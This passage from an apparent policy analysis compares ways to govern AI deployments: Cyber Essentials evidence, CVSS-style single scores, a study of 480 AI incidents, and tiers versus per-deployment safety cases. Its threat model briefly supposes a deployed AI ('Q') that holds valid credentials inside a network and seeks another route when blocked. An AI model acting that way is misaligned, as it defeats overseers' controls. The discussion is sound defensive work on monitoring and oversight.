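*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues) tested the five controls against 200 randomly chosen software flaws, of which 137 affected at least one of four small firms. The controls would fully deal with 95 of the 137 (69%), partly deal with 40 (29%), and do nothing about two. Most of the partial cases depended on a supplier releasing a fix. The study assumed that the firms applied the controls almost perfectly, and it excluded insiders, phishing and targeted attacks.

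The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the British technology department (DSIT), cites earlier work by the same lead researcher for the claim that the controls mitigate 99% of such flaws. That figure appears to count partial mitigation as success. The difference between partial and full mitigation matters in a cost model because a flaw that stays open until a supplier acts can still cause most of the loss.

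*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 45 real incidents from one security company's files and marks where a control could have stopped each one. The five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most attacks at the first stage. Once an attacker was inside, organisations often also needed back-ups, staff awareness, logging and monitoring. The researchers knew how each attack unfolded, which makes it easier to find a control that would have stopped it. Still, the finding supports including logging and monitoring in the minimum for AI, since a missed deployment is one where the first defence has already failed.

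DSIT reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. The UK government has since raised the figure to 92% and described it as "proving it works".

It doesn't prove that. In 2024, The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that fewer than 1% of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate. Those that volunteer, or that need one to win a contract, may also be more careful in other ways. DSIT's survey found that certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. DSIT also concedes that it is hard to measure how many attacks the scheme prevents, so its evaluation relies largely on self-reports. *Mind the security gap* notes high-profile compromises at organisations that were certified at the time.

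None of these percentages can replace the 50% in the worked example. Cyber Essentials is meant to stop outsiders who use widely available tools, whereas Q is already inside the network with valid credentials and can look for another route when one is blocked. The studies still make it plausible that a short list of cheap controls prevents a good share of ordinary failures, but they provide little evidence about the main danger from P, because no firewall stops a persuasive message that P was allowed to write.

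### The analysis of 480 AI incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database for signs that organisations had met nine duties under the EU AI Act, European data-protection law and NIST's voluntary risk framework.

Organisations discovered only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues found that organisations had fully or partly complied with the EU Act's post-release monitoring duty in 87.5% of the internally detected cases and 5.3% of the others. They conclude that internal monitoring may be the most valuable step an organisation can take.

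The very large gap is weak evidence for a minimum. The favourable figure rests on 21 of 24 cases. The coding also counted how an incident was detected as evidence of monitoring, so an organisation that caught its own incident was likely to pass for that reason alone. The study measures documented compliance, so it doesn't show that monitored systems caused less harm.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge selection bias in such records and warn against treating the result as causal. They also excluded malicious misuse, so the sample has little bearing on the main dangers of P and R.

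Their proposed remedy has three tiers and a small set of minimum controls. Every system needs an assessment before release, but monitoring is recommended rather than required in the lowest tier. This seems inconsistent with their main finding, because a dangerous system wrongly placed in that tier could go unmonitored.

Mumtaz and colleagues did not compare their tiers with a single score, and neither the vulnerability studies nor the Cyber Essentials studies tested the four designs on AI deployments. The claim that a profile with a minimum does best therefore rests on reasoning and on parallels from other fields. Researchers could test it directly by building 40 simulated deployments, applying each of the four designs to all of them, and having the same attackers try to cause harm under each design. They would need to record both the damage and the cost of the controls, since the most expensive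 design could otherwise come out best simply because it applies more controls.

### What a single score does well

A single score puts deployments in order. A team that can review only ten of 300 deployments this month needs to know where to start, which isn't always clear from a list of profiles. A single score is also easier to communicate, since a hospital manager can act on "8 out of 10" without knowing how cyber risk differs from loss of control.

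A single score is also simpler to enforce. After the payment-card industry added CVSS to its security standard in 2007, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. An inspector can check such a rule in minutes. Under a profile, a developer can dispute every rating and every measure that follows from it.

These advantages are real, but a single score is harder to use than it looks. In the Microsoft sample, so many flaws had the same CVSS score that a list of the top 20 had to include 198. Hellsten and colleagues found that a flaw's scores under two versions of CVSS differed by 1.5 points on average, and by 5.7 in one case. They also cite a survey of 196 professional users, whose ratings differed from person to person and changed over time. An inspector can quickly check a score against a limit, but checking that the score is right takes much longer.

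A developer can keep most of the benefits of a single score by publishing the highest rating and using the full profile of ratings to choose controls. A regulator could write an equally simple rule, such as requiring outside review for any deployment with a rating of 4.

A developer whose products all raise the same danger, such as cyber misuse, gains little from rating three other dangers in detail. It could use a single score and put the effort it saves into the minimum controls, which reduce losses under either design.

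### A safety case for every deployment

A rival view is that developers should not use tiers at all. Each deployment has its own users, permissions and weaknesses, so each should have its own safety case. Q and R would share a top tier, yet almost nothing in R's safety case would apply to Q. Tiers may also do harm if a developer applies the listed measures without thinking further. If every deployment had a full safety case, a dangerous one could not escape scrutiny by being placed in a low tier.

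This view is right about the most dangerous deployments. For Q, a list of measures is at best a starting point, and a good safety case should be able to require more measures than the tier does.

Requiring a full case for every deployment is harder. If an independent reviewer needs two weeks for each case, 1,000 deployments would occupy more than 40 reviewers for a year. Reviewing only the 80 deployments that the assessors identified in the worked example would occupy three or four. A developer that requires a full case for some deployments and only a page for others has created tiers, and it should say how it assigns them.

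The extra cases might still be worth writing. In the worked example with a minimum, each missed deployment carries an expected loss of 50, which full measures would reduce to 10. Finding all 20 and applying full measures would save another 800, or 0.87 for each of the 920 low-tier deployments. At $100,000 a unit, that justifies spending up to about $87,000 on each case, before counting the cost of the stronger measures. If the cases uncovered only five of the misses, the limit would be about $22,000, and a full case with its own tests and outside review could easily cost more.

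Safety cases can also repeat the original mistake. If Q's register entry leaves out a permission, its safety case may leave it out too. The minimum controls would still give a reviewer logs and network records to compare with the safety case.

A small developer with three deployments could reasonably skip the tiers, apply the minimum controls, and write a safety case for each deployment. A large developer could write full safety cases for its top tier and for a random tenth of its other deployments. In the example, those 92 extra cases would include two of the 20 misses on average. This is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely in one year, but repeating the sampling would gradually improve the estimate, which a developer can't get from its ratings alone.
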